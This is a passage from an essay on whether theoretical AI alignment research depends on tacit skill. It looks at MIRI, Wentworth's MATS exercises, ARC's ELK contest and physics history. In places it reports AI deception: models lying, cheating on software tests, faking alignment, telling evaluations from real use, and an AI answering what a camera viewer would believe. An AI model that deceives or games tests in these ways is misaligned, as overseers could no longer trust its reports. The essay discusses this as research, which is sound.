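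Talent probably explains some of the shortage. MIRI selected heavily for it, and Yudkowsky believed he had an unusual amount of one kind. In the September discussion he said that Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas. He added that with another ten like him "something might go right". Yudkowsky had not trained Christiano, and the remark suggests that Yudkowsky valued independence more than agreement with his own views. Still, an exceptional person in a small field may stand out as much because of motive as because of talent. Yudkowsky complained that most people preferred projects they knew would succeed and lead to a paper. He expected more funding for the field to produce only more low-quality work.

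Yudkowsky did think that Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, had done good work on formalising the shutdown problem, and that current and former staff had come up with useful ideas "here and there". One was Jessica Taylor's quantilization, in which an AI chooses at random from among the better options instead of always taking the best one, which may be an extreme action that nobody intended. So MIRI had people who could do original theoretical work by his standards, even if none of them replaced him.

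There is also some evidence that MIRI's researchers could train newcomers. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, was the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, written with Garrabrant and three others. The paper warns that training may produce a system with its own goals, different from those it was trained for. MIRI was extremely happy with how much new research in the wider field used the paper's ideas, so at least one important concept had spread through writing. In 2020 Hubinger began mentoring Xu and Adam Shimi, and MIRI lists an essay by each of them from that year. Xu's is about whether the usual training method produces AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and Shimi's explains one of Christiano's ideas.

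Two essays in a year is a modest result, and both pupils may have been skilled enough to write them anyway. They were also doing conceptual work on current AI training methods rather than agent foundations. But they had a mentor, ideas to build on and questions of a manageable size. Yudkowsky's test of writing the list unprompted allows for none of these.

MIRI's record can't show that a tacit skill was the main obstacle, because MIRI kept its 2017 programme private and never found out how far capable readers could get with a full written account. The people who worked in the office had the contact that outsiders lacked, and the programme still failed. MIRI's experience fits the view that theorists have skills they can't describe, but secrecy, poor explanation, scarce talent and a possibly mistaken theory explain much of it without that assumption.

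### The team after MIRI

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put informing policymakers and the public ahead of research. Later that year it parted ways with its agent foundations team. MIRI based the decision on how much time it thought was left, so the decision doesn't show that the researchers couldn't do the work or teach it.

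Some of them have continued their research elsewhere. Sam Eisenstat has developed condensation, a theory of how to organise information so that it is easy to use later. One aim is to explain when two agents that organise the same information efficiently will arrive at similar concepts. Demski has written an introduction to the theory for other researchers, continuing the group's habit of explaining one another's ideas. Both men had years of practice at MIRI, however, so their later work does not show whether a newcomer could learn to do the same from their papers.

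Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, has mostly left the field. He helped found the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes research into technology that would let parents choose some of their children's genes. One of his reasons is that alignment may be too hard for the people now working on it, and that a later generation with more people of exceptional intelligence would have a better chance.

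## Attempts to teach theoretical alignment research

MIRI could train only a few people in person, so its researchers also wrote down what they thought a newcomer needed. Other organisations and researchers later ran exercises and a prize contest, or published lists of open problems. Most of this material is public, so we can ask how far people get with it when they have little contact with its authors.

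### What to read, and how much

In 2014, MIRI replaced an old list of recommended courses with *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, by Nate Soares. The old list had helped Soares himself start on the way to becoming a MIRI researcher. In the new guide, he sent readers to the first 18 chapters of a set theory textbook, the first four of one on computability and logic, and the first five of one on probability. After that they could pick a topic and read its main papers in a recommended order. When Soares discussed the guide on LessWrong, under *MIRI research guide*, a reader who had once got lost in MIRI's papers was glad of the order. Advice like this takes little effort to write down and saves the reader a lot of time.

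Soares also explained some of the open problems. One of his examples is a short computer program that represents a universe containing an agent. The agent can output One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, medium or high outcome respectively. It wants the high outcome but falsely believes that Two leads there, so it outputs Two and gets the medium one. Three would have been better, but the agent is a fixed part of a fixed program and can only output Two, so it is unclear what "would have happened" if it had output Three. Replacing the agent's code with "Three" works here, but if another part of the universe predicts the agent by running a copy of its code, it is not obvious whether to replace the copy too.

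A reader can learn from this what the problem is, but Soares did not try to explain in the guide why anyone should work on it. He wrote for readers "who are already extending us significant charity" and promised the arguments in later documents. He listed only what people needed to follow MIRI's current research, which excluded the standard AI textbook.

One reader, a programmer, thought it was a serious mistake to leave out an AI textbook and used an argument from the book to explain why. If a goal is k steps away and each step offers b choices, searching from the start means looking at about bᵏ possibilities, but searching from both ends and meeting in the middle takes only about 2bᵏᐟ². With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 possibilities instead of a million. The programmer concluded that theorists should also work backwards from AI systems that people could build. Soares replied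 that Claude Shannon had described an algorithm for perfect chess in 1950, long before a practical program could beat the world champion, and that nobody had yet done the equivalent for alignment. Even the choice of prerequisites therefore depended on a disputed judgement about where the research was going. Soares later added an AI textbook.

Some people worked through the list alone. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, posted notes in *Becoming Stronger* on one textbook after another, including books on set theory, linear algebra, statistics and AI. By late 2022 Turner was mentoring newcomers to alignment research. Turner started with books but may have learned as much from other people. Nobody knows how many readers began the same list and gave up.

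Soares wrote that people could join MIRI by attending a workshop and getting to know the researchers, or by solving an open problem from MIRI's online forum. He warned that forum posts could be "quite opaque", because researchers wrote them for colleagues who already shared their understanding. A self-taught reader who had finished the textbooks therefore faced discussions written for people who had personal contact with the researchers.

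By 2019 the guide had hardly changed in four years, and MIRI wanted people to use a different approach. Its new *Alignment Research Field Guide* (MIRI, 2019) advises against treating research as "study, then contribute", because there is always more to read and people who wait until they know enough may never begin. MIRI suggested that they write down what confuses them, choose the most interesting question, and keep restating it until it becomes a claim that is definitely true or false. It suggested that people with no questions announce that they must know how to solve the whole problem, then explain the solution until they get stuck. MIRI said that much of its own progress came this way.

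MIRI also made the change because it did not want alignment to depend on the few people close to its staff, or to have a hundred newcomers all asking the same questions. The problem is like lifting a cubic metre of iron, which about 150 people together are strong enough to do, but only ten or so fit around it.

The new advice describes researchers' work better than a reading list can. But MIRI also told readers to follow their own taste, which is risky for anyone whose taste is poor. Beginners who pursue an unpromising question with great curiosity will think they are doing what MIRI recommended, and they have no teacher to tell them otherwise.

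Soares's page now recommended Scott Garrabrant's exercises on fixed point theorems to readers who wanted problems with definite answers. A fixed point is a point that a function maps to itself. Every continuous function f that sends numbers from 0 to 1 to numbers in the same range has one. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so it must equal 0 for some x in that range, and there f(x) = x. A student can check a proof like this without asking anybody at MIRI. Garrabrant considers fixed point theorems central to agent foundations, and logical induction relies on one to set its prices.

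Garrabrant had found introductory courses in every branch of mathematics helpful, and later courses much less so. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on similar questions, also favours breadth. In his *Study Guide*, he argues that a problem nobody understands probably needs tools from outside its own field, and that seeing a tool once or twice is usually enough to recognise where it might apply. He suggests keeping ten or twenty hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

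MIRI warned against too much reading, but Wentworth recommends a lot of it, from control theory to synthetic biology. He took four courses and read three textbooks to learn linear algebra well. A critic thought this was too much preparation before a student starts on the real problem. In the critic's view, the hard part is deciding which property an AI system should have before anyone formalises it, and textbooks on economics or dynamical systems do not teach that.

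Wentworth notes that alignment researchers give "wildly different recommendations", which mostly follow the paths they took themselves. This may be because there are several good ways into the field, or because each researcher has generalised from their own experience alone.

### Wentworth's exercises

In the summer of 2022, Wentworth tried out his ideas by training about a dozen participants in MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. In *MATS Models* (2022), he describes dividing them into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who wrote up the team's work and helped the others express their ideas.

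The third job is an attempt to deal with tacit knowledge directly. Wentworth credits Soares with the claim that at most two people can take part in turning a vague intuition into mathematics, and that the second should only help the first. The helper asks for examples and repeats the idea in other words, but makes no suggestions, because it is easy to replace somebody's half-formed idea with a different one by accident. Participants practised this in pairs. One of them tried to state a conjecture while the other kept asking questions:

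1. *Tell a concrete story.* Somebody wants ten people to come to a party on a particular night. If each of them could spend the evening in 20 ways, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion, and the host wants one of them.
2. *Make a concrete claim.* All ten invitations must give the same time and place. If half of them differ, the party fails.
3. *Generalise it.* To steer part of the world into a small set of possible states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
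4. *Put it into mathematics.* Wentworth's attempt is that many of the host's actions must rank near the top when scored by E[log P′(X)]. Here X is the state that results, P′(X) is how probable that state is among successful parties, and E is the average over everything the action might lead to.
5. *Wiggle it.* Change whatever the formula allows to change, and see whether the story still makes sense.

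Wentworth does not apply the last step to his party example, but a smaller party shows how that step can expose a mistake, in this case letting X describe one guest's evening instead of the whole party. Suppose there are two guests, who always arrive when they are told to, and successful parties are equally likely to start at seven or at eight. If X describes one guest's evening, an invitation for seven and an invitation for eight both score log ½. A host who sends one of each therefore does as well as a host who sends two for seven, although the guests would arrive an hour apart. If X describes both guests' evenings together, two matching invitations still score log ½, but mismatched invitations produce a state that never occurs at a successful party, so P′(X) is 0 and the score is minus infinity.

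The partner can find this out without knowing any agent foundations, by asking what kind of thing X is and refusing to accept a vague answer. Wentworth reports that practically everyone is too polite at first, and advises partners to be "really annoying" about asking for examples.

John Wentworth trained another group that autumn. A participant called Rohan recorded what they did each day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met online four times a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. Rohan enjoyed trying to define the boundary of an agent mathematically, but did not get far with the experiments on neural networks and never finished an essay explaining some mathematics. In the conjecture exercise, Rohan could not think of a suitable conjecture in time and used a statement that "didn't really make sense".

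Wentworth replied that he had run this exercise badly. Many participants had turned an intuitive concept into mathematics without claiming anything about it. He said he should have stressed that a conjecture needs some properties to assume and others to derive from them. The party example also lacks a claim until somebody adds one, for instance that any host who reliably fills the room must have chosen high-scoring actions. Earlier groups, whom Wentworth had selected differently, had not needed this advice. This is as clear a case of relational tacit knowledge as the laser's capacitor, because Wentworth did not know what the participants lacked but could write it down in a sentence once he found out.

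One exercise was harder to run without Wentworth. Participants had to design quick experiments that would give them a useful view of a system and might reveal things they had not thought to ask about. Wentworth had to tell the groups how well their ideas did this, and he thought the exercise needed more work before it would be clear to others. He may have been using a tacit skill, or he may not yet have found the right description. His personal judgement was less important at the end of the course, when he commented on everyone's plans. Rohan thought most of the value came from interesting things Wentworth happened to say, which people could also get by reading a lot of his posts.

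In *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth estimated that the training saved participants at least three of the roughly five years he thought it normally took to get from the "first few bad ideas which everyone has" to potentially useful work. He also called the programme scalable and hoped to hand most of it over to other people, which suggests he didn't think it depended on working beside him.

The estimate is only Wentworth's impression of how good the participants' project ideas were, with no similar group of untrained people for comparison. Other researchers also disagreed about which ideas were bad. His leading example of a bad idea was training an AI to help with alignment, which one colleague considered a reasonable research topic. A participant who gave up that idea may have matured, or may just have adopted Wentworth's taste. He gave little feedback on the content of people's ideas so that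 they would not defer to him. People told him the exercises were valuable, but he had "no idea" whether the skills would last.

MATS also chose its participants carefully. According to *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022), applicants had to answer "potentially hard" questions set by the mentor they wanted. Anyone who did well on these could probably do some of the work already. Thomas Larsen, one of Wentworth's summer participants, then trained with Soares and worked at MIRI. MATS quotes him as saying that the programme gave him a much deeper view of the alignment problem. He later founded an organisation that campaigns for AI safety policy, and now works at the AI Futures Project. His successful career isn't evidence that anyone taught him to do agent foundations.

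### A contest anyone could enter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) let outsiders try its research without training them first. In early 2022, it offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the subject of the report that Christiano later compared with Yudkowsky's list.

ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners watch through a camera, but a thief, or the AI itself, might tamper with the picture. They want to train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, and they can reward it only in cases simple enough for them to check. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, explains that two quite different habits would earn the same rewards. The AI could tell the truth, or it could say whatever a person watching the camera would believe:

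| What happened | Picture on the camera | Truthful answer to "Is the diamond there?" | What a viewer would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty case | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can check only the first two cases, where the answers agree. Entrants had to propose a training method that would also favour the truth in the third case.

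ARC treats such problems as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which it fails. For example, the builder might penalise slow computation, on the theory that imitating a person takes extra work. The breaker replies that the AI's model of the vault may be vastly larger than any person's. Translating that model into an honest answer could then take much longer than working out what a viewer would believe, so the penalty would favour imitation. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the difficulties ARC already knew about, and an entry could win if ARC had to think of a new one to break it.

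This is close to the set of homework exercises Yudkowsky had wanted a few months earlier. Entrants could study earlier moves, try one of their own and find out why it failed. ARC invited them to ask "dumb questions" and offered to comment on rough outlines. Karnofsky thought the method was good for research too. He worried that theorists could easily spend years on "fake progress", but in this game they can find out that an idea fails the same day they think of it.

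The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and gave money to more than a quarter of them. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 entries $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. None won the top prize of $50,000, which ARC had reserved for a proposal with a promising idea it had not considered, or one that it needed a new idea to break.

In *ELK prize results*, ARC's judges wrote that most entries explored approaches they had also thought of, and that entrants converged on the same ideas more than they had expected. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach theory in writing. Within weeks, people who had read a long technical report came up with ideas that had taken its authors some time to find. They could not all have done so if this kind of work required an apprenticeship. The contest provides less evidence that reading a report can teach people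 to find ideas its authors missed.

Not all the entrants were beginners. They included Victoria Krakovna, who was a mentor in MATS later that year. Karnofsky ran a foundation and did not do technical research. He spent perhaps 20 to 30 hours on the contest, and ARC wrote in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that his proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on its board. But he had also read a draft of the report and asked its authors in person why some very simple steps would not solve the problem. They had assumed readers would see why, and after he asked, they added an explanation that later entrants could read.

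Karnofsky described the contest as mainly a way for ARC to find people to hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. A prize can help by giving capable people a reason to try, but it does not show how much of their ability they gained by taking part.

### Problems written out for outsiders

Staff on the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project write out problems so that mathematicians and computer scientists can work on them without first joining an alignment group. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers questions about how AI systems learn and how they behave in new situations. For each topic, it explains the problem and why it matters, then separates questions that people have studied from those where the institute knows of no earlier work, which an outsider could spend months finding out.

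Some proposed training methods come with a proof that the AI will be honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in a thousand and the system makes a million decisions, the proof still allows a thousand failures, any of which might be serious. The institute asks how to limit what the system can do in those cases.

Another question comes from the work of Vanessa Kosoy, whose "learning-theoretic agenda" aims to prove guarantees about agents that learn. Many of these guarantees concern *regret*, the reward an agent loses because it did not know its environment from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60 per cent of plays and another on 40 per cent. Someone who knows this plays the better machine 100 times and expects $60. A learner who spends ten of the 100 plays on the other machine to find out that it is worse expects $58, so the regret is $2.

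An ideal learner would consider every hypothesis a computer could express and favour the simple ones, but no computer could run it. The institute therefore asks for a more limited language for hypotheses, one that still favours simple ones but lets a computer find the best plan and calculate the regret in polynomial time. A specialist in learning theory could start on this problem right away, whatever they think about the dangers of AI.

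Other questions leave more to the reader, including one about debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. Truthful explanations may be more consistent with one another than deceptive ones. If so, each extra rule that debaters must follow would eliminate false arguments faster than true ones. UK AISI asks researchers to formalise and test this hypothesis. They must first decide how to measure the room for false arguments, and with a poor definition they could prove a correct theorem that has nothing to do with honesty. Researchers in agent foundations face the same difficulty when they choose definitions.

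Outsiders who solve a published problem would show that people can do useful alignment theory without an apprenticeship. But because someone else used their own taste to choose the problem, solving it wouldn't show that the outsiders could have chosen it themselves, a skill the institute's staff may have learned from other researchers.

### Learning in company

Kosoy's ideas have also spread through personal teaching, since Kosoy was another of the MATS mentors in winter 2022. Earlier, MIRI paid the basic expenses of local groups, called MIRIx, that wanted to work on open problems, and it wrote its field guide mainly for them. When MIRI announced the guide, groups in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver were among those starting or becoming more active.

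MIRI's staff thought that most research conversations go best between two people at a time. In the field guide, they call the person with the idea the transmitter and the other the receiver. The receiver repeats the idea in different words, or asks which of two possible meanings is right. The receiver holds off on criticism until the idea is clear, because an early objection can make people drop it before anyone understands it. Anyone else present should do less than a tenth of the talking and watch for moments when both speakers agree on something that neither understands.

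Visitors to MIRI's office might have picked up these habits by watching, but would probably have found them hard to describe. MIRI described them in a few pages, and Wentworth's exercise with the party trains much the same skill. So at least some of what theorists learn from being around one another can be written down, although a reader still needs a partner to practise with. One reader of the field guide thought it better than anything else they had read about discovering ideas in a group, but their enjoyment of the advice is little evidence of what the groups discovered.

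MIRI also advised the groups to be strict about membership and to let a few trusted people turn newcomers away without giving a reason. This may improve the meetings, but if a group then does good work, nobody can tell whether its members learned anything there or whether the organisers picked people who were already talented.

The same problem affects the newer places where theorists meet, such as the ILIAD conferences and the agent foundations fellowships of 2025 and 2026. People who travel to a conference on the mathematics of alignment are already unusually keen, and fellowships pick the applicants who seem most likely to succeed. It can also take years to tell whether theoretical work is valuable, so a list of essays written by the end of a summer is weak evidence of success.

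A fellowship with more good applicants than places could measure its effect better, at little cost, by choosing fellows at random from the strongest applicants and sending the rest of that group the same reading and exercises. Three years later, mathematicians who did not know who had attended could compare what the two groups had proved, and other researchers could judge whether the theorems were worth proving. If those who stayed home had done as well, that would suggest that attending in person adds little to the reading and exercises.

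## Whether tacit skill favours experiments over theory

A funder with money for alignment research could pay for experiments instead of fellowships in theory. One argument for doing so is about tacit skill:

1. Making advanced AI safe will take tacit skill, such as a feel for when a test result is misleading.
2. People acquire tacit skill only through hands-on work.
3. Only empirical research is hands-on.
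4. Therefore empirical research builds a skill that alignment needs, and theory does not.

The conclusion follows from the premises but is fairly narrow. Theory might have other benefits that outweigh this one, and the premises don't show how much the skill is worth.

### What advocates of experiments believe

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, wrote in a 2022 online discussion that "the vast majority" of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover is empirical, whether measured by hours or credit. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen, with ARC's work the main exception. She mentioned that she was married to ARC's founder.

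One comment in that discussion comes close to the first two premises. Some readers had been unimpressed by research on getting AI systems to point out dangers in one another's output. The commenter defended this research and thought its main purpose was to get good at something people will need later, and to build up tacit knowledge and infrastructure. A paper about such work will disappoint anyone looking for a new picture of the whole problem, just as a company's account of how it improved its performance reviews adds little to economic theory.

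More recent arguments for experiments are about learning from mistakes. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, published *Alignment is not solved*. He recalls that nobody could be sure language models would stay aligned as developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. One worry was that models would pursue goals of their own and become deceptive. Among the early models, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests. Even so, Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as they improve their models. The article also quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn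 from it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more guarded in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes.

Leike, Garriga-Alonso and Barak base their case on what researchers learn by testing real systems. It does not depend on the third premise, so they could all be right even if theorists get plenty of hands-on practice.

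### Calculating as practice

The third premise is the weakest. Theorists calculate, try out definitions and attempt proofs, and they get stuck in ways that people who only read do not. The young physicists at Princeton learned Feynman diagrams by calculating together.

Luis Reyes-Galindo worked in theoretical physics for over ten years and then studied it as a sociologist. For his doctoral thesis, *The Sociology of Theoretical Physics* (2011), he asked physicists whether anything important guided their work besides experiments and mathematics. Everyone he asked named physical intuition, but they struggled to define it. One fell silent for a long time and then said it was "very, very difficult to describe". Michael Berry, a theorist at Bristol, asked why Reyes-Galindo expected an answer at all, but then gave a fairly good one. He said intuition comes from having studied so many problems that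 a new one reminds you of an old one almost unconsciously.

The physicists described their training as an apprenticeship. A supervisor gives the student a real research problem, which the supervisor may only half understand, and suggests methods that have worked on other problems. The supervisor hopes the student will get further. One interviewee compared this to learning from an artisan, except that artisans may be more systematic.

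One of Berry's favourite tricks shows the difference between a tool and the skill of using it. The Poisson summation formula turns one infinite sum into another that may be much easier. Suppose a physicist has to add up e^(−πn²/100) for every whole number n, positive, negative and zero. The terms shrink slowly, and it takes about forty of them to get five decimal places. The formula turns the sum into

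10 × (the sum of e^(−100πk²) over every whole number k)

The term for k = 0 is 1, and all the others are smaller than 10⁻¹³⁰, so the answer is 10 for all practical purposes.

Anybody can look up this formula, and Berry found it in a paper. He quickly realised that it was a very general idea and has since used it on half a dozen problems. When asked about such things, he said, "don't ask me how because I don't know". He had learned other methods from his doctoral supervisor.

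Reyes-Galindo classes physical intuition as somatic tacit knowledge, with the mind taking the place of the body. He reasons that it can't be relational, because relational knowledge is what people leave out, whereas intuition is inexpressible. The interviews don't establish that intuition is inexpressible. Physicists who cannot define it in conversation might still be able to write down much of it, as Berry did when he explained what the formula is useful for. Harry Collins supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent test of his categories. But the interviews are good evidence that theorists learn by working on real problems under supervision, which is all that an opponent of the third premise needs to show.

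Empirical researchers also need some of the theorist's skills. Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment experiments, gives conceptual direction a weight of 10 per cent in a list of skills in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. This skill involves working out which questions matter and noticing when a project has lost direction.

### Practice without correction

Faster feedback is a better argument for experiments than hands-on work is. Practice improves judgement only if people find out when they are wrong, and experimenters usually find out sooner. Conceptual researchers often have only one another's opinions to check their work against, so they may pass on mistakes as readily as skill.

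Suppose a supervisor teaches a student ten rules of thumb, three of which are wrong. If each project has a 50% chance of exposing each wrong rule, after three projects the student will still believe an average of about 0.4 wrong rules (3 × ½ × ½ × ½). If the chance is 5%, the average is about 2.6, and the student will probably teach the remaining wrong rules to somebody else.

The theorists interviewed in the thesis described habits that they pick up in this way. One remembered a colleague who wanted to start every problem with the Laplace transform. The colleague was good at solving problems, and the habit did little harm. But the same interviewee said that theorists usually work on what their early training equipped them for, "not necessarily problems that one thinks are important". Alignment researchers who choose problems this way could spend years on mathematics that is correct but addresses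 the wrong problem.

Physicists have traditionally relied on measurement to limit the damage. Orzel (2013) notes in *Experiment and theory in the popular imagination* that Feynman, Schwinger and Tomonaga came from a culture of concrete calculation, where nobody considered a result complete until it agreed numerically with experiments. Luis de la Peña, one of Reyes-Galindo's interviewees, called mathematics an indispensable tool, but said that when it is not "submerged in physics, things usually go wrong".

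Max Planck's work on the radiation from hot bodies, which Reyes-Galindo also discusses, shows how a measurement can correct a theorist. Let x be the frequency of the radiation divided by the temperature, in suitable units. In the older theory, the amount of radiation depended on the factor e^(−x), and Planck thought he could derive this from thermodynamics. It worked for high frequencies, but new measurements at low frequencies called for something closer to 1/x. In 1900 Planck tried 1/(eˣ − 1), which behaves correctly at both ends:

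| x | Older factor, e^(−x) | 1/x | Planck's factor, 1/(eˣ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.2 | 0.0068 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 | 9.5 |

Planck at first regarded this as a lucky guess, and he needed some weeks of very hard work to find a physical reason for it. Discussion with colleagues who shared his view of thermodynamics, however long, would have been less likely to show him the mistake.

Mathematics can correct a theorist too. In Scientific American's *Theoretical physics is pointless without experimental tests*, the astronomer Avi Loeb points out that Einstein came to reject gravitational waves, which detectors confirmed in 2015. However, when Einstein tried to prove in 1936 that the waves do not exist, another physicist found an error in the argument, and Einstein changed his conclusion before the paper came out, without waiting for a detector.

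Researchers disagree about how to judge a theory without experiments. Inverse's *Theoretical physics the scientific method and the damage done* reports on a heated Munich conference of physicists and philosophers on this question. Richard Dawid, one of the organisers, argued that physicists can confirm a theory by its explanatory power, its consistency or the lack of viable competitors. George Ellis and Joe Silk had answered in print that only experiments can test a theory. Dawid's criteria would give conceptual alignment research limited support, because a lack of competitors means little when only a few dozen people have looked for any.

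Experimenters may also learn to be confident for bad reasons, because their results can be misleading. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) found that recent AI models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the situation looks fake. A critic of Barak's graphs argued that developers keep training away the misbehaviour they can see, so a model will eventually look aligned whether it is or not.

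Researchers also need concepts to interpret a measurement. Someone replying to Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found very different published figures. A reader can't choose between the figures, or reconcile them, without thinking about what each experiment measured.

Carlsmith's division of the field is more useful than the one between experiment and theory. He thinks alignment research is easier to evaluate when researchers can check it by experiment or with formal methods such as machine-checked proof. This puts a theorist who proves that a training method has some property in the same group as the experimenters. The argument about correction is strong against work that has neither kind of check, such as choosing definitions in agent foundations.

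### Theorists who borrow experience

Theorists can benefit from experiments without doing any. Reyes-Galindo studied how this works by interviewing more than twenty theorists at eight universities, nearly all in permanent posts. *Linking the subcultures of physics* (Reyes-Galindo, 2014) quotes a senior theorist who said that people can do excellent work without knowing how to tighten a screw, but who also called experiment a fundamental guide and said that theorists must know the limits of the experiments they rely on.

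Most of them have to take these limits on trust. One theorist said he could learn how the Large Hadron Collider works if he spent three years on it, but he would have had to give up his own research to do so. Reyes-Galindo found that what theorists can learn depends on how close they are to the people who do the experiments:

| Contact with experimenters | What theorists rely on | What they can learn |
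|---|---|---|
| Close | Trust in people they know | Tacit skill as well as written results |
| Through others | Trust in go-betweens and institutions | Written results and some relational knowledge |
| None | Suspending doubt | Written results only |

A few go-betweens can make a large difference. The leader of a group that analysed data from LIGO, the gravitational wave observatory, did not know the detector's staff well enough to telephone them. One of his doctoral students spent four months at the detector and came back able to explain what odd features in the data meant. Another theorist regularly suggested new experiments to a laboratory and learned from hearing why they were too hard.

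These cases also count against the second premise. Reyes-Galindo notes that the go-betweens did not need to be able to run the experiment. They learned much of what their colleagues needed by spending time and talking with experimenters.

A theorist in alignment could do the same with a team that trains language models. The visit would be less useful for questions about systems that nobody has built, but the theorist might find that existing agents lack a property that all agents were supposed to have.

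### Nuclear weapons designers and the end of testing

Nuclear weapons designers had theory, computer simulations and full-scale tests, but said they still depended on judgement. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories for a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The designers described a feel for what would work and for when to trust a simulation. They had developed it over years of moving between theory, simulations and test results, and senior designers passed it on to younger ones as they worked together.

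A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic", and outsiders can't judge how good the attempt was.

By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good nuclear weapon designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that the number was shrinking fast as people retired. Many designers feared the end of testing because they would then have to rely much more on explicit knowledge, especially simulations. Weapons scientists who wanted testing to continue warned that judgement could fade within three to five years, citing the testing pause of 1958 to 1961.

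The designers had an interest in saying so. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a test ban, and some may have been an elite group's attempt to protect its jobs. The designers' estimates of how long it took to train a newcomer are probably more reliable than their predictions of decline, because the laboratories had trained many newcomers.

If the designers were right, a laboratory can lose its judgement even if it keeps its staff. Younger designers would still learn from older ones, but neither group would have test results to show them when they were wrong. Conceptual alignment researchers have been in roughly this position from the start.

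### Will the skill still be useful?

Skill with today's AI systems will stay useful only if later systems resemble them. Leike and Garriga-Alonso expect progress to be gradual enough for researchers to adapt. Evan Hubinger, who moved from MIRI to Anthropic, is less sure that much can be inferred from recent success. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He would find it hard to choose between an average person's values and those of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, if both had time to think their values through. But he expects alignment to become harder.

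In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, in small models. The agents' best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and in longer conversations of a kind they had not trained on. This is encouraging, and it is some direct evidence that methods can carry over, but the increase in size is modest. The evidence also concerns an explicit method, so it doesn't show that a researcher's feel for one generation of models applies to the next.

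The agents' best methods also beat ideas from experienced human researchers. So for failures that are easy to measure, human skill may lose its value because machines have acquired it, even if future systems closely resemble today's. This weakens the original argument where it looked strongest, since experiments with quick, clear results give AI agents the same good feedback they give people.

Theorists' skills are less tied to any one kind of system. Someone who has learned to find the flaw in a proposed definition of honesty can use that skill whether the AI is a neural network or something else. But a theory that applies to every possible agent may imply little about the ones people build.

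AI is catching up with theorists as well. In the spring of 2026, Africa, a researcher comparing fields for funders, tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-defined mathematical work six to twelve months after empirical machine learning. A lag that short would give human theorists little extra time.

Work that nobody can easily check is different. Carlsmith proposes automating the research that people can evaluate, then using the results to help automate the rest safely. AI companies have similar plans, which Cotra discussed in an interview with Robert Wiblin in October 2025. None of the companies had by then said what share of their AI systems' labour would go to alignment under these plans. Until such a plan succeeds, people will have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an AI's answer makes sense. The models tested on research proposals did little better than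 chance at predicting experienced researchers' preferences. If those who claim to have conceptual skill really do, it may therefore be the kind of skill that people need for longest.

### Keeping a skill in use

Both kinds of skill can disappear when a group breaks up. Papers and code survive, but MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason to expect tacit knowledge to be easier to re-create than it was to create. A funder who closes a group and decides to restart the work five years later may have to pay for the training again.

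Regular recruitment matters more than size. Suppose newcomers take five years to become useful, as the weapons designers said, and leave after ten, so each provides five useful years. A group that always wants at least one trained member must recruit somebody every five years, starting well before its last expert leaves. Nobody has measured how long an alignment theorist takes to train, although Wentworth's guess for the early stages was also about five years.

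Empirical skill seems less likely to be lost for now. AI companies need people who can make their models behave as intended, so they will employ and train them whether or not a charity pays for it. Agent foundations has no such employers, and MIRI's team has already dispersed. A modest grant could therefore do more to preserve theoretical skill than empirical skill, even if Cotra is right that most of the work ahead is empirical.

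That is worth doing only if the group has a skill to preserve. The members' confidence in one another cannot tell a funder whether it does, but the funder can ask them to work in ways that expose mistakes. The members could spend part of each year on problems with a formal answer, let outsiders try to break their proposals, and record which approaches they expect to fail before anyone tries them. They could also send a student to work with an empirical team for a few months, as the LIGO group did. If their judgement is good, these records would help to show it, and newcomers could study them even if the group later broke up.
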